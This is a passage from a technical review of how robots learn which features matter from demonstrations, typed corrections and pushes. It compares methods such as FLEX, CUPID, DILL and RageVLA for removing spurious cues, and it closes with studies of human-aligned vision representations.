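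The simulated tests gave ALGAE an unrealistic advantage. The software decided when to stop by comparing paths using the true features, which the robot is supposed to discover. In a home, a person would have to judge whether the robot had found the right features. ALGAE also has no way to remove a wrong guess.

### FLEX: adding, generalising and masking

FLEX (2026) starts from a typed correction and can make three kinds of edit to the feature list. Suppose the list contains the distances to the goal and to a bowl, and the person types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!"

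GPT-4o first checks whether the existing features already cover the correction. Here they don't, so it proposes the distance to the laptop as a new feature and writes code for it. It then summarises the purpose of the correction, in this case protecting electronics from spills, and broadens any feature that purpose applies to. Finally, it marks each feature separately as relevant or irrelevant.

| After this edit | Distances in the feature list |
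|---|---|
| None | Goal, bowl |
| Add | Goal, bowl, laptop |
| Generalise | Goal, bowl, electronics |
| Mask | Goal, electronics |

The order matters because the laptop feature has to exist before GPT-4o can broaden it. The correction determines which features count, and an algorithm then relearns their weights from demonstrations.

Earlier methods make similar edits. ALGAE adds features, LGA removes them, and GIFT generalises from one object to others with the same purpose. Generalising was easier in the FLEX experiments than it would be in a home, because every object came with a list of properties. The laptop was listed as "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic", and the phone as "lightweight", "metal" and "electronic". The instructions allowed GPT-4o to generalise only to a listed property, so it had to choose the right category but didn't have to come up with one.

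### Seven navigation scenarios

The first experiment used a 9-by-9 grid. In one version, the robot had to reach a goal while avoiding a hot stove and a kettle, and a fridge was irrelevant. The correction was "Don't burn yourself on the stove." The seven scenarios started with different faulty lists, so that each needed a different combination of edits.

The researchers compared FLEX with ALGAE and two other methods. One started with an exhaustive list and could only mask features. The other had GPT-4o rewrite the whole list in one step. The scores again run from 0 to 1:

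| Edits needed | FLEX | ALGAE (add only) | Mask only | One-step rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalise | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask and generalise | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

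An irrelevant feature did little harm by itself, but one that was too narrow did much more. ALGAE couldn't remove the fridge from the feature list but still scored 0.95, presumably because the learning algorithm gave the fridge a low weight.

ALGAE's score of 0.59 in the "add and mask" scenario is odd, because adding only the stove would have given it the same list as in the "mask" scenario, where it scored 0.95. It probably added something else. Some of FLEX's lead may therefore come from better prompts, since the researchers ran ALGAE with its original ones. Switching off FLEX's edits one at a time would have better isolated their effect. The scenarios also don't measure how often people's corrections need each edit, because the researchers constructed them to cover every combination.

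The researchers also ran each edit separately 105 times. Adding went wrong in 8.6% of trials, generalising in 5.7% and masking in 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would contain an error, and only 39% of sequences of five corrections would have none. FLEX's high scores suggest that many errors are harmless or that later corrections fix them.

### Five corrections in a row

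In the next experiment, a simulated arm went through a sequence of five scenes and kept its edited list from one to the next. This is the coffee sequence:

| Stage | Scene | Correction | Edit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A bowl | "Go near the bowl" | Add the bowl |
| 2 | A laptop appears | "Don't spill on my laptop" | Add the laptop |
| 3 | The bowl overlaps the laptop | "Wait, ignore the bowl now" | Mask the bowl |
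| 4 | A phone overlaps the laptop | "Good, don't spill on my laptop" | None apparent |
| 5 | The laptop is gone | "Don't spill on my phone too" | Broaden laptop to electronics |

The user's first correction is wrong, and the robot later has to undo it. In two similar sequences, the arm carries a lit candle past flammable objects and a bowling ball past fragile ones.

After each correction, the researchers tested the robot on all five stages. FLEX reached a high score after one or two corrections and stayed there. The other methods needed more corrections, and their scores fell as corrections accumulated. These methods had added spurious features, failed to broaden old ones and fitted their lists too closely to the latest scene.

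FLEX's early success on the later stages suggests that GPT-4o broadened "laptop" to "electronics" before anyone had mentioned a phone. The broader feature was correct because the researchers had defined the true preference as avoiding all electronics. If the user had cared only about the laptop, the robot would have made needless detours.

### Twelve people typing corrections

Twelve people then used FLEX, ALGAE and the mask-only method on three tasks, with a different method for each task. They watched the robot's current motion and the desired motion in simulation, and typed a correction at each of the five stages. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for task performance, understanding what they wanted, and avoiding unintended changes. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the mask-only method only for understanding what they wanted. Ratings for ease of use did not differ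 significantly.

The researchers kept participants away from the physical arm because some of the baselines made it move erratically, so no participant corrected a moving robot. The researchers later combined the typed corrections with expert demonstrations recorded on the real arm, and FLEX had learned the right reward by the end of the sequence.

The researchers also assigned the preferences, such as avoiding electronics while carrying coffee. The study therefore shows that people can describe the difference between two motions in a way FLEX can use. It doesn't show that FLEX can discover a person's own preferences, or that people notice errors without a desired motion for comparison.

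### Noticing that no feature fits

People may push the arm instead of typing. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, showed how a robot can tell from a push that its list may lack a feature. It estimates its confidence that the known features explain the push:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\|u_H\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\right)}.$$

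Here $u_H$ is the person's push, $u^*$ is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, $k$ is the number of joints, and $\lambda$ is a constant that sets how heavily effort is penalized.

Suppose the robot's only feature is the cup's height above the table. If someone presses the arm straight down, almost all of the effort goes into changing the height. With $k = 7$ and $\lambda = 1$, if the push has strength 10 and the gentlest push that would change the height as much has strength 9.5, the confidence is 0.36. If the person twists the cup upright instead, the height may change slightly, but a push of strength 2 would have changed it as much. The confidence is then about 0.04, so the robot barely changes its weights.

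Twelve people tested this method on a real robot arm. When their corrections concerned a feature the robot lacked, its motion ended up significantly closer to the desired motion than with a method that learned from every push. The two methods did not differ significantly when the robot already had the feature. Low confidence only prevents the robot from learning the wrong thing, so it still has to get the missing feature from another source, such as a feature trace or a typed correction.

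A robot can fail to detect that a feature is missing from its list when a listed feature correlates with the missing one. In a separate test, 12 people demonstrated keeping a coffee cup away from their own body, a feature the robot lacked. Some of their paths also happened to avoid a laptop, which was a feature on the robot's list. From one such path, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person was avoiding the laptop.

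A robot's confidence can also be low when the relevant feature is already on its list. When people demonstrated keeping the cup close to the table, they lowered it gradually, but the robot's model predicted that they would lower it at once. Because of this mismatch, the robot was unsure after a single demonstration, even though its list included height. With all 12 demonstrations, it identified the right feature.

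### Asking about a neglected feature

In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (May 2026), Merker and colleagues look for listed features that the demonstrations barely taught. Their method can't detect a feature missing from the list. It relies on people controlling the features they attend to. If someone keeps the cup level in every demonstration, its tilt hardly varies. If their distance from the laptop varies widely, they may not care about it, or they may have been too busy watching the cup.

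The robot compares each feature's variance in the demonstrations with its variance in simulated ones, where the demonstrator either pursued or ignored the feature. It then names the feature that was probably neglected, for example by saying "I am uncertain how to handle" the distance to the laptop, and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. The learning algorithm uses the new demonstrations mainly to learn about the named feature and the old ones mainly to learn about the rest.

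In simulation, the robot received ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then up to five more. Asking about the suspected features generally improved the reward faster than asking about random ones.

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm to carry a mug. Depending on the condition, the robot gave them no guidance, showed them its current motion, or named a feature. The experimenters always supplied the correct feature, so the study did not test whether the robot could identify it on its own. On a scale from 0 to 1, the learned reward's score rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 when the robot showed its motion.

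This small gain depended on how the algorithm weighted the demonstrations. When it weighted old and new demonstrations equally, the score fell by 0.017, even though the robot had named the feature. When the researchers applied the special weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were not significant. But that weighting is well justified only when the robot has named a feature, because only then is it clear what the person was trying to show. Much of the question's value is therefore that it determines how the algorithm should interpret the answer.

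The question was also ambiguous. Some participants took "distance to the laptop" as a request to stay as far away as possible. Others demonstrated a safe working distance and moved closer than they had without the question. Naming the feature did not significantly reduce people's workload. Five participants preferred having the feature named, five preferred seeing the robot's motion, and two preferred no guidance.

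### Showing a scene in which the robot would have succeeded

People often can't say which features matter. In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) first asked five people to pick out the relevant properties in simulated tasks, and none did better than chance. Two chose too many properties because they weren't sure what would affect the robot. The other three left out relevant ones because they didn't imagine other scenes. For example, when the task was to put an object on a blue pan, they selected the target's colour but not its shape, because they assumed it would always be a pan.

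The DFA method asks people to judge a concrete change to the scene. Suppose a robot trained on ceramic mugs crashes when it tries to fetch a glass one. The person demonstrates the task once. Software then edits the scene to look for the smallest change that would make the existing policy act as the person did. If changing the mug to ceramic is enough, the software shows the person that version and asks whether the material should matter. If they say no, it copies the demonstration with the mug in every available material and trains the policy further on the copies.

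This approach could help a robot that fails to pick up a coffee cup because the usual bowl is missing. If the robot succeeds when the bowl is put back, the person can say that the bowl shouldn't matter. The software then adds copies of the demonstration with and without the bowl, so the bowl's presence no longer correlates with picking up the cup. DFA also works with policies that compute actions directly from images and have no readable feature list.

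Twenty people gave 240 answers in three simulated settings. They were significantly better at identifying the cause of a failure after seeing the edited scene. When the edited property mattered to their assigned goal, they recognised this 79% of the time. The other 21% of answers could have trained the robot to ignore something important, such as colour when the person wanted the blue object.

More accurate answers led to more efficient retraining, but the researchers retrained policies on simulated feedback that was right as often as the participants had been, not on individual participants' answers. The demonstrations came from an ideal demonstrator. DFA also needs a list of properties to try and software that can edit the scene convincingly. In the experiments, the software could change colours and shapes and add or remove objects, but not move them.

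### How repairs go wrong

A robot may err because a feature has the wrong weight, even though the feature list is right. If someone says "Stay *even further* away from the laptop", the distance to the laptop is probably already on the list. FLEX's developers acknowledge that it ignores the part about how far, so relearning the weights from the same demonstrations won't change the robot's behavior. Adding another feature wouldn't correct the weight either. It would be safer to get a new demonstration and relearn the weights first, and to edit the list only if no weights fit.

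The right weight for a feature sometimes depends on the circumstances. In an example from Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, distance to a stove matters only when the stove is hot, so no fixed weight on that distance is right for both a hot stove and a cold one. Broadening the feature to "distance to heat sources" doesn't help, because the distance stays the same when the stove cools.

A feature list is harder to correct when the person's preferences are unusual, because GPT-4o decides what to add, broaden and remove. Peng and colleagues state that ALGAE works only when the language model's priors match what the person wants. FLEX can also miss preferences that appear only in the demonstrations, because GPT-4o is given just the instruction and all the corrections when it decides whether to mask a feature. If someone steers around their grandmother's bowl without mentioning it and then complains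 about the laptop, GPT-4o may mask the bowl, and relearning the weights can't restore its influence.

The hardest faults to correct are those the person never sees. In stage 4 of the coffee sequence, the phone lies against the laptop, so a robot that avoids only the laptop also avoids the phone, and the person has no reason to correct it. The fault appears only when someone takes the laptop away, and in a real home the robot might spill coffee on the phone before anyone notices the fault.

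Showing people the feature list might help, since someone who reads "distance to laptop" may think of the phone. But participants in DFA's pilot study struggled to imagine this kind of change. Software could instead simulate the robot's next motion with objects added or removed and show the person any result that looks risky. DFA edits scenes only after a failure, but similar edits could also test a robot that appears to be working.

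## Fixing the problem without asking people for reasons

People can use tags, gaze recordings, comparisons and typed corrections to teach a robot which features matter. Engineers can also weaken the correlation that misleads the robot, since it learns to rely on a spurious cue only because the cue accompanies the right action in training. They can collect more varied demonstrations, discard harmful ones, or alter the training data so that the cue stops predicting the action.

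### How pooled datasets create spurious cues

A large dataset can still be full of spurious cues. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of more than a million robot recordings from many separate projects. In simulation, they told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three picked up a Coke can instead, a task found only in a different part of the collection.

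Each project records its own tasks in its own rooms with its own cameras. When the projects' recordings are pooled, the camera angle helps predict the task, even if it doesn't within a single project, because the angle indicates which project a recording comes from and each project includes only certain tasks.

Xing and colleagues calculate how strong this effect is for two equally large sub-datasets. Let $u$ be what should determine the action, such as the instruction, and let $v$ be something irrelevant, such as the camera angle. The two are independent within each sub-dataset, and the sub-datasets have no values of either in common. Then

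$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)} = \frac{4}{C+4}.$$

Here $I$ is the number of bits of information that $u$ and $v$ share, $H$ is entropy (a measure of variety), and $C$ is the sum of the entropies of $u$ and $v$ within both sub-datasets. If each project has one task and one camera angle, $C$ is 0 and the correlation is a perfect 1. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common angles, $C$ is 8 and the correlation falls to 1/3.

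However, $I$ itself is 1 bit in both cases, because the camera angle still identifies the project with certainty. Variety within each project makes the cue less informative relative to everything the policy has to learn, but doesn't remove it. Removing it requires the projects to share tasks or camera angles.

Xing and colleagues also give an upper limit on the correlation, which falls to zero when both sub-datasets cover the same values. This limit is too optimistic because it ignores how often each value occurs. Suppose the cup is on the left in 90% of one kitchen's demonstrations and the lamp is on in 90%, while in another kitchen both figures are 10%. Both kitchens cover both cup positions and both lamp settings, so the limit is zero. Yet in the pooled data, the lamp setting correctly predicts the cup's side 82% of the time.

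Their experiments in LIBERO used the kind of swapped-camera test described earlier, and mostly support the idea. More variety within each group of demonstrations and less distance between the groups generally reduced reliance on the camera angle. But when they increased the number of angles from 2 to 10 by giving each task its own angle, a small VLA's success in the swapped scenes dropped to zero.

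They also fine-tuned π0 on a real arm with two objects, each filmed from a different angle, and tried two remedies:

| Training data | Shortcut degree | Success with angles swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one angle each | 0.60 | 20% |
| The same, plus a third object filmed from both angles | 0.00 | 75% |
| The same two objects, plus generated images from the other angle | 0.15 | 55% |

Adding the third object worked, which is surprising because the original two still appear from only one angle each. A policy could fit all the data by following the instruction for the third object and the camera angle for the other two. Instead, the network apparently learned the simpler rule of always following the instruction.

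The researchers could design these remedies because they knew which cue was misleading the robot. They acknowledge that their analysis does not identify which cues policies pick up from the full collection. They recommend keeping a factor constant if it is hard to vary properly, which is sensible as long as it also stays constant when the robot is in use.

### Demonstrations from many places

Recording demonstrations in many places varies hundreds of details at once, so nobody has to list the possible cues. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) provides strong evidence that this works for single tasks. In one afternoon, four people with handheld grippers recorded enough demonstrations to train one policy to fold towels and another to unplug chargers. They recorded 50 demonstrations per task in each of 32 places, using a different object each time. In eight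 new places with unfamiliar objects, the towel policy succeeded in 87.5% of 40 trials and the charger policy in 90% of 40.

The number of places mattered much more than the number of demonstrations. With 8, 16 and 32 places, performance levelled off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 total demonstrations, or 50 per place. The shortfall from a perfect score shrank roughly as a power of the number of places, so the last few points require many more places. By extrapolation, a robot would need demonstrations from 1,191 places to average 0.99 at putting a computer mouse on its pad.

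Varied demonstrations worked only with a good image encoder. In a water-pouring task, a policy scored 0.90 when the researchers took a pretrained encoder and trained it further on the demonstrations. It scored 0.03 when they trained the same encoder from scratch and 0.00 when they left the pretrained one unchanged.

*π0.5* (2025) extends the evidence to a large VLA and longer household tasks, such as putting away laundry. The developers collected about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in about 100 homes, along with data from other robots and the web. They varied the number of training locations from 3 to 104 while keeping the number of distinct samples the same. Performance in unseen mock homes generally improved with more locations. With 104 locations, the model performed about as well as a control trained on data from the test homes, so the added locations almost closed the generalisation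 gap for these tasks.

Without the other data, even a policy trained in the test homes did significantly worse. Some of this data contained human explanations, although the developers don't call them that. People labelled the steps of longer tasks, such as "pick up pillow", and drew boxes around relevant objects, and the model learned to predict both. The experiment with different numbers of locations doesn't show how much these labels contributed.

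Ai and colleagues report "first signs of compositional generalization" in π0.7, the 2026 successor, meaning that the model recombines skills from different tasks. It operated new kitchen appliances and folded laundry with a robot for which it had no laundry data. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began offering its latest models to outside developers, who can fine-tune them on their own recordings.

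Fine-tuning can bring spurious cues back. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0, which had already learned from a large and varied robot dataset, and the model still came to rely on the camera angle. A developer who adapts a newer model with 50 demonstrations from one kitchen should therefore check for the same problem.

### Discarding harmful demonstrations

If a dataset already contains some useful exceptions, engineers can give them more influence by removing other demonstrations. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, do this by estimating how each demonstration affects the robot's success. They run the trained policy, score each run $\tau_i$ as $R = 1$ for success or $-1$ for failure, and calculate for each demonstration $\xi$

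$$\Psi(\xi) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{R(\tau_i)}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau_i}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big),$$

where $m$ is the number of runs and $T$ is their length. The term $\Psi_a$ estimates how much more likely the robot would have been to take action $a'$ in situation $s'$ if training had put more weight on the demonstrated action $a$ in situation $s$:

$$\Psi_a = -\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a' \mid s')^{\top} B^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(s,a).$$

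Here $\ell$ is the cloning loss and $B$ is the matrix of its second derivatives. The factor $-B^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell$ approximates how the extra weight would shift the policy's parameters, and the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta$ converts that shift into a change in the action's probability.

Suppose a demonstration has a total influence of 0.1 on the actions in a successful run and 0.3 on those in a failed run. Its score is $(0.1 - 0.3)/2 = -0.1$, so it contributes more to failure than to success. The engineers discard the demonstrations with the lowest scores and retrain the policy.

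The 120 demonstrations for the bookshelf task mentioned earlier had this make-up:

| Background | Book alone (horizontal pull) | Another book on top (vertical pull) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 60 | 20 |
| Dark | 0 | 40 |

The original policy succeeded in 11 of 25 trials (44%) against the white background. It often pulled horizontally and made the upper book fall. CUPID used 25 scored runs to identify horizontal pulls against white as the harmful demonstrations. After the researchers filtered out half of the data, success rose to 21 of 25 trials (84%). The 95% interval for the improvement is wide, at about 16 to 64 percentage points.

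Another method learned to tell successful scenes from failed ones, but it appeared to attribute failures to the book on top instead of the background. CUPID avoids this mistake because it traces the robot's actions back to the demonstrations that made them more likely.

However, filtering can't add combinations that are missing from the demonstrations. Nobody demonstrated pulling out a lone book against a dark background, so the remaining data still allows the rule "if the background is dark, pull vertically". The tests used only white backgrounds, so they didn't check whether the robot had learned this rule. The coffee demonstrations have a bigger gap, because the bowl is beside the cup in all of them. CUPID can also choose among newly collected demonstrations, but someone first has to record one with the bowl elsewhere.

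CUPID can fix failures that no account of the demonstrators' reasons would have prevented. In another task, 80 demonstrations slid a recycling bin into place and 40 lifted it. The researchers then changed how weight was distributed inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and always failed. After curation, the policy succeeded 84 to 88% of the time, even though neither the demonstrators nor the robot could have seen the change.

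People still decide which scenes to test, what counts as success and how many demonstrations to discard. If they never test a stacked book against a white background, they will have no failure to trace. Discarding too many demonstrations can also make the policy worse, and in one simulated task, removing almost any of them did so. Estimating the scores takes about as much computing as training the policy. For large models, developers can reduce the computing needed by filtering the data with a small policy, since data filtered this way for two other tasks also improved the larger model π0.

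### Training a policy to ignore visual changes

Another way to break a correlation is to alter the recordings and train the policy to ignore the alterations. DILL, the method that Kim and colleagues tested on LIBERO-Plus, does this for changes in viewpoint, surroundings, camera properties and image quality.

Two encoders first learn from altered clips of about 158,000 recordings. The task encoder has to produce similar vectors for two altered versions of the same clip, and the domain encoder for different clips altered in the same way. Both use the loss

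$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_i^+)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k^+)/\tau\big)},$$

where $z_i$ and $z_i^+$ are the vectors for a matching pair, $\mathrm{sim}$ measures their similarity and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss is low when each vector is closer to its partner than to the other vectors in the batch. A further term discourages the two encoders from capturing the same information.

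The VLA then learns to predict the task encoder's vector for the next few frames. It computes its actions from this prediction and a summary of the current scene. Training discourages overlap between that summary and the domain encoder's vector. The robot doesn't need either encoder once it is in use.

Kim and colleagues compared several versions in their test with swapped camera angles:

| Policy | Success | Shortcut degree |
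|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VLA | 0% | 0.73 |
| Predicts the future using an ordinary video encoder | 0% | 0.65 |
| Predicts the future using the task encoder | 44% | 0.06 |
| Full DILL | 58% | 0.05 |

A representation that ignored the visual changes made a large difference, but predicting the future did little by itself. The same was true on a real robot, where DILL raised success in following commands from 29.7% to 80.2% when the misleading cues were swapped, and a version that represented the present instead of the future reached 83.3%.

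DILL also performed better under changes that were not included in its encoder's training, such as cast shadows, moving backgrounds and clutter. Its success rate was 6.9 points lower in these new scenes than in unchanged ones, compared with a drop of 20.1 points for the ordinary VLA. DILL without future prediction succeeded slightly less often in the new scenes than the full version (77.2% versus 82.0%), but the reported margins overlap.

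The method assumes that none of its four kinds of change affects the right action. It offers little protection against misleading cues that these changes leave unaltered. For example, two altered versions of a coffee clip normally show the bowl in the same place beside the cup, so the task encoder can learn the bowl's position as part of the task. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that correlations involving object layouts, starting positions or demonstrators' habits would need further measures.

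### Moving the objects in simulation

Singh and Kanjilal did vary the layout when they trained RageVLA. Their software divides each simulated demonstration into phases, such as reaching and placing, and links each phase to one object. It then moves the objects and adjusts the gripper's path:

$$\tilde T_{e} = \tilde T_{o}\,T_{o}^{-1}\,T_{e}.$$

Here $T_e$ and $T_o$ are the original positions and orientations of the gripper and the object, and the tildes mark the new ones. If the gripper was 5 cm above the cup, it will also be 5 cm above the cup's new position. The software also moves tasks to other rooms and tables, and rewords the instructions. It runs every new motion in the simulator and keeps only those that complete the task. This produced 132,610 training examples from 50 demonstrations for each of 130 tasks.

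Linking a phase of the task to an object is a judgement about what matters in that phase. If the reach is linked to the cup, the gripper's path follows the cup, while the bowl can move independently. The training data then contains the same information as a person's statement that only the cup's position matters, although the software never presents it as an explanation.

The developers also allowed only small movements for instructions like "the bowl next to the plate", so that the description would stay true. They didn't vary colours or textures, and RageVLA did poorly on some tests that changed them. On a group of longer tasks, it succeeded 45% of the time when objects looked different, compared with 92% for π0.5.

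RageVLA did much better than π0.5 when objects were moved from their usual places. With the target 28 cm away along one axis, RageVLA succeeded 86.5% of the time, compared with 10.5% for π0.5. Along the other axis, the rates were 49.5% and 7%. All of these results come from simulation, and π0.5 had learned only from the original demonstrations.

Part of the improvement may come from RageVLA's object-centric encoder, which turns the camera image into a list of objects with their positions and orientations. On layouts not used in training, its median position error was under 3 mm. The list gives the cup and the bowl separate numbers, so the policy doesn't have to separate them from pixels. When Singh and Kanjilal removed the list during testing, success stayed at 96.5% in the original layouts but fell from 96.5% to 69% when objects had swapped places.

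An object list makes cues easier to separate, but it includes both the bowl and the cup without showing which one matters. Someone also has to choose which kinds of object the encoder recognises. Singh and Kanjilal didn't test the list and the rearranged demonstrations separately, so how much each contributed is unknown.

### When an alteration removes a needed cue

Randomly changing colours is a standard way to make image-based policies more robust, but it can remove the information the person used to choose an action. Suppose a person puts a cup under a coffee machine when its light is green, which means the machine is ready, and fetches water when the light is red, which means the tank is empty. If the software recolours the light at random but keeps the recorded action, the light no longer indicates what to do. Unless something else in the scene indicates it, the best the policy can learn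 is to choose the more common action every time.

Shifting all the colours in the image together is less harmful, because the policy could still compare the light with something whose colour it knows. Mirroring the image causes a similar problem for instructions like "put the cup to the left of the bowl", unless the software also changes the instruction and the action to match. Kim and colleagues point out that even a background pattern can be a spurious cue in one setting and part of the task in another.

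Choosing an alteration therefore means deciding which features people don't use. An engineer usually makes this decision once for many tasks, without asking the person who demonstrated them. This saves a lot of time when the decision is right for all the tasks, as it often is for image noise. Deciding once for many tasks is riskier for colour, position and orientation.

### Comparing the costs

The remedies shift human work to different places:

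| Remedy | Reported human work | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Many places, one task | 1,600 demonstrations in 32 places | Which places and objects to include |
| π0.5 | About 400 hours of mobile-robot data, plus other data and labels | What to record and label |
| CUPID | 25 scored runs, besides the demonstrations | What to test and how much to discard |
| DILL | Demonstrations of each new task | Which visual changes are irrelevant |
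| RageVLA | 50 demonstrations per task | How objects may move and which motion belongs to which object |

For the cup and the bowl, the easiest fix is to move the bowl. This takes about as long as attaching a beacon and requires no equipment or new training method. If the person already suspects that the bowl is the problem, a few varied demonstrations are probably a better use of time than an explanation.

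Explanations are more attractive when there are many possible cues, or when demonstrations can't separate them. A dashboard light comes on because the driver brakes, so no ordinary drive shows braking without the light. In a home with a built-in coffee machine, the person can't demonstrate the task with the machine somewhere else. Other combinations would be dangerous to stage, such as spilling hot coffee near a child. Simulation or image editing can sometimes supply the missing examples, but only for things that the software can change convincingly.

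Collecting data in 32 places took roughly eight person-hours per task, assuming a four-hour afternoon, which is far longer than it takes to tag a cup. But the resulting policies also worked with new objects in new rooms, whereas tagging a cup as important doesn't train an encoder to recognise cups it has never seen. A company that sells robots to thousands of homes can spread this effort over all of them, but someone teaching one robot in one kitchen may gain more from a few minutes of explanation on top of a model that already recognises most cups.

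None of the studies discussed here compares the two approaches with equal human time on a large pretrained policy. CIVIL's user study matched the teaching time, but its policies learned a single task, and the researchers didn't ask the people who only gave demonstrations to vary the scene. GazeAct did use π0.5, but it trained the versions with and without gaze on the same demonstrations, so it doesn't show what the same effort would have achieved if spent on varying the scenes. A direct comparison would give two groups of people the same model and the same number of hours. One group would explain or mark what matters, and the other would vary everything they could. Researchers would then test both robots in scenes where the suspected cues no longer accompany the right action.

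## When human features are the wrong target

The features a person reasons with are a good target only if they suit the robot's task and body. To teach them to a robot in practice, people must also be able to report them and must mostly use the same ones. Robotics researchers have rarely tested these assumptions. Vision researchers have come closer by comparing people's representations with those of hundreds of image-recognition networks.

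### Comparing judgements of similarity

Vision researchers can't observe a person's representation directly, so they infer it from which things the person finds similar. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) used 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people, who looked at three pictures of objects and picked the odd one out. A network's answer is computed by comparing the distances between its embeddings of the pictures. Random guessing matches people's answers 33% of the time, and no network can exceed about 67% because people disagree with each other.

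In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) compare how a person and a network judge whether one item is closer to a second item or to a third. Their alignment score is the share of these judgments on which the two agree. They also calculate the correlation between the person's distances and the network's.

Here is a small example with four photographs of a kitchen counter. The person compares them only by the cup's position, and the robot's representation contains only the bowl's position:

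| Photograph | Cup | Bowl |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| B | 10 cm | 50 cm |
| C | 30 cm | 20 cm |
| D | 70 cm | 60 cm |

For the person, A is closer to B (10 cm) than to C (30 cm). For the robot, A is closer to C (20 cm) than to B (50 cm), so they disagree. Four photographs give 12 such comparisons, and the person and the robot agree on 6, the number expected from guessing. The rank correlation between their distances is 0.03. If the bowl had always moved with the cup, they would have agreed on all 12 and the correlation would have been 1.

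A perfect score in these scenes still doesn't show which features the policy uses. Suppose the representation has two entries, the cup's position and a tenth of the bowl's position. The cup's position now mostly determines the distances between scenes, so the robot agrees with the person on all 12 questions, even though the bowl has moved independently of the cup. But the policy can multiply the second entry by 10 and send the gripper to the bowl. A similarity score gives little weight to features that are small in the representation, but a policy can amplify them.

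*Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, a survey by Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), also warns that similarity comparisons do not show whether two representations capture the same information. Similarity judgments pose a further problem for robots because people usually make them without a task in mind. Someone comparing photographs of a counter may well take the bowl into account, even if they would ignore it when reaching for the cup.

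### A U-shaped relationship

Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured the alignment of 491 vision models with more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. They then compared the five most aligned models, the five closest to the average and the five least aligned. The models had all learned from ordinary photographs, and these are their accuracies on more difficult images:

| Test images | Most aligned | Average | Least aligned |
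|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fool most classifiers | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

The pattern was similar when the models learned new categories from a few examples. Alignment predicted about 20% of the variation in learning from a single example per category. The relationship was weaker for pictures of clothing and weakest for handwritten digits, which look least like the images used to measure alignment.

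Sucholutsky and Griffiths had predicted the U shape from information theory. Suppose a teacher describes a new object by answering similarity questions, and the learner's representation disagrees with a fraction $\epsilon$ of the answers. The number of answers the learner needs is then proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1 + \epsilon\log_2\epsilon + (1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon)}.$$

With 10% disagreement, the learner needs 1.9 times as many answers as it would with no disagreement, and with 30% it needs 8.4 times as many. At 50%, the answers are useless. At 90%, the learner again needs only 1.9 times as many, because it can reverse every answer.

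This explanation for the success of poorly aligned models is doubtful because it requires them to disagree with people more than half the time. A model with a useful but unrelated representation would disagree only about half the time. The formula implies that such a model could learn nothing from people, but in practice it can learn from labelled images. The left side of the U may also partly reflect the BEiT family of models, which all had very low alignment and learned well from few examples.

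For robotics, the finding is a reason not to assume that a little more alignment always helps. But it comes only from comparing existing models. To find out whether alignment causes the improvement, researchers have to change a model's alignment.

### Training on human judgements

In the 2023 study of odd-one-out answers, Muttenthaler's team adjusted networks' representations with a linear transformation $W$. If $S_{ab}$ is the similarity between pictures $a$ and $b$, the network's probability of choosing them as the closest pair among $i$, $j$ and $k$ is

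$$p(a,b) = \frac{e^{S_{ab}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}.$$

Choosing $W$ only to make people's answers more probable made the networks worse at other tasks. In one network, only 12.2% of images kept the same nearest neighbour. Adding a term that penalised changes to these local relationships preserved the nearest neighbour for 76.3% of images, and the networks became better at learning from few examples and at detecting unusual images. Human judgements evidently improved the broad arrangement of the representation, but following them too closely destroyed useful detail.

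Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) extended this approach with AligNet in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. They fitted a large network to the human answers, used it to label many new sets of three images, and trained other networks on those labels. With one labelled example per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. On photographs that most classifiers get wrong, accuracy rose by an average of 5.6 percentage points. The networks also got better at recognising new kinds of a familiar category, such as poodles after training on Dalmatians.

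Some of the gain in alignment came from the large network rather than from people. On questions about broad categories, one network's agreement with people rose from 36.1% to 56.2% when it learned from the large network without any human data, and to 67.7% with the full method.

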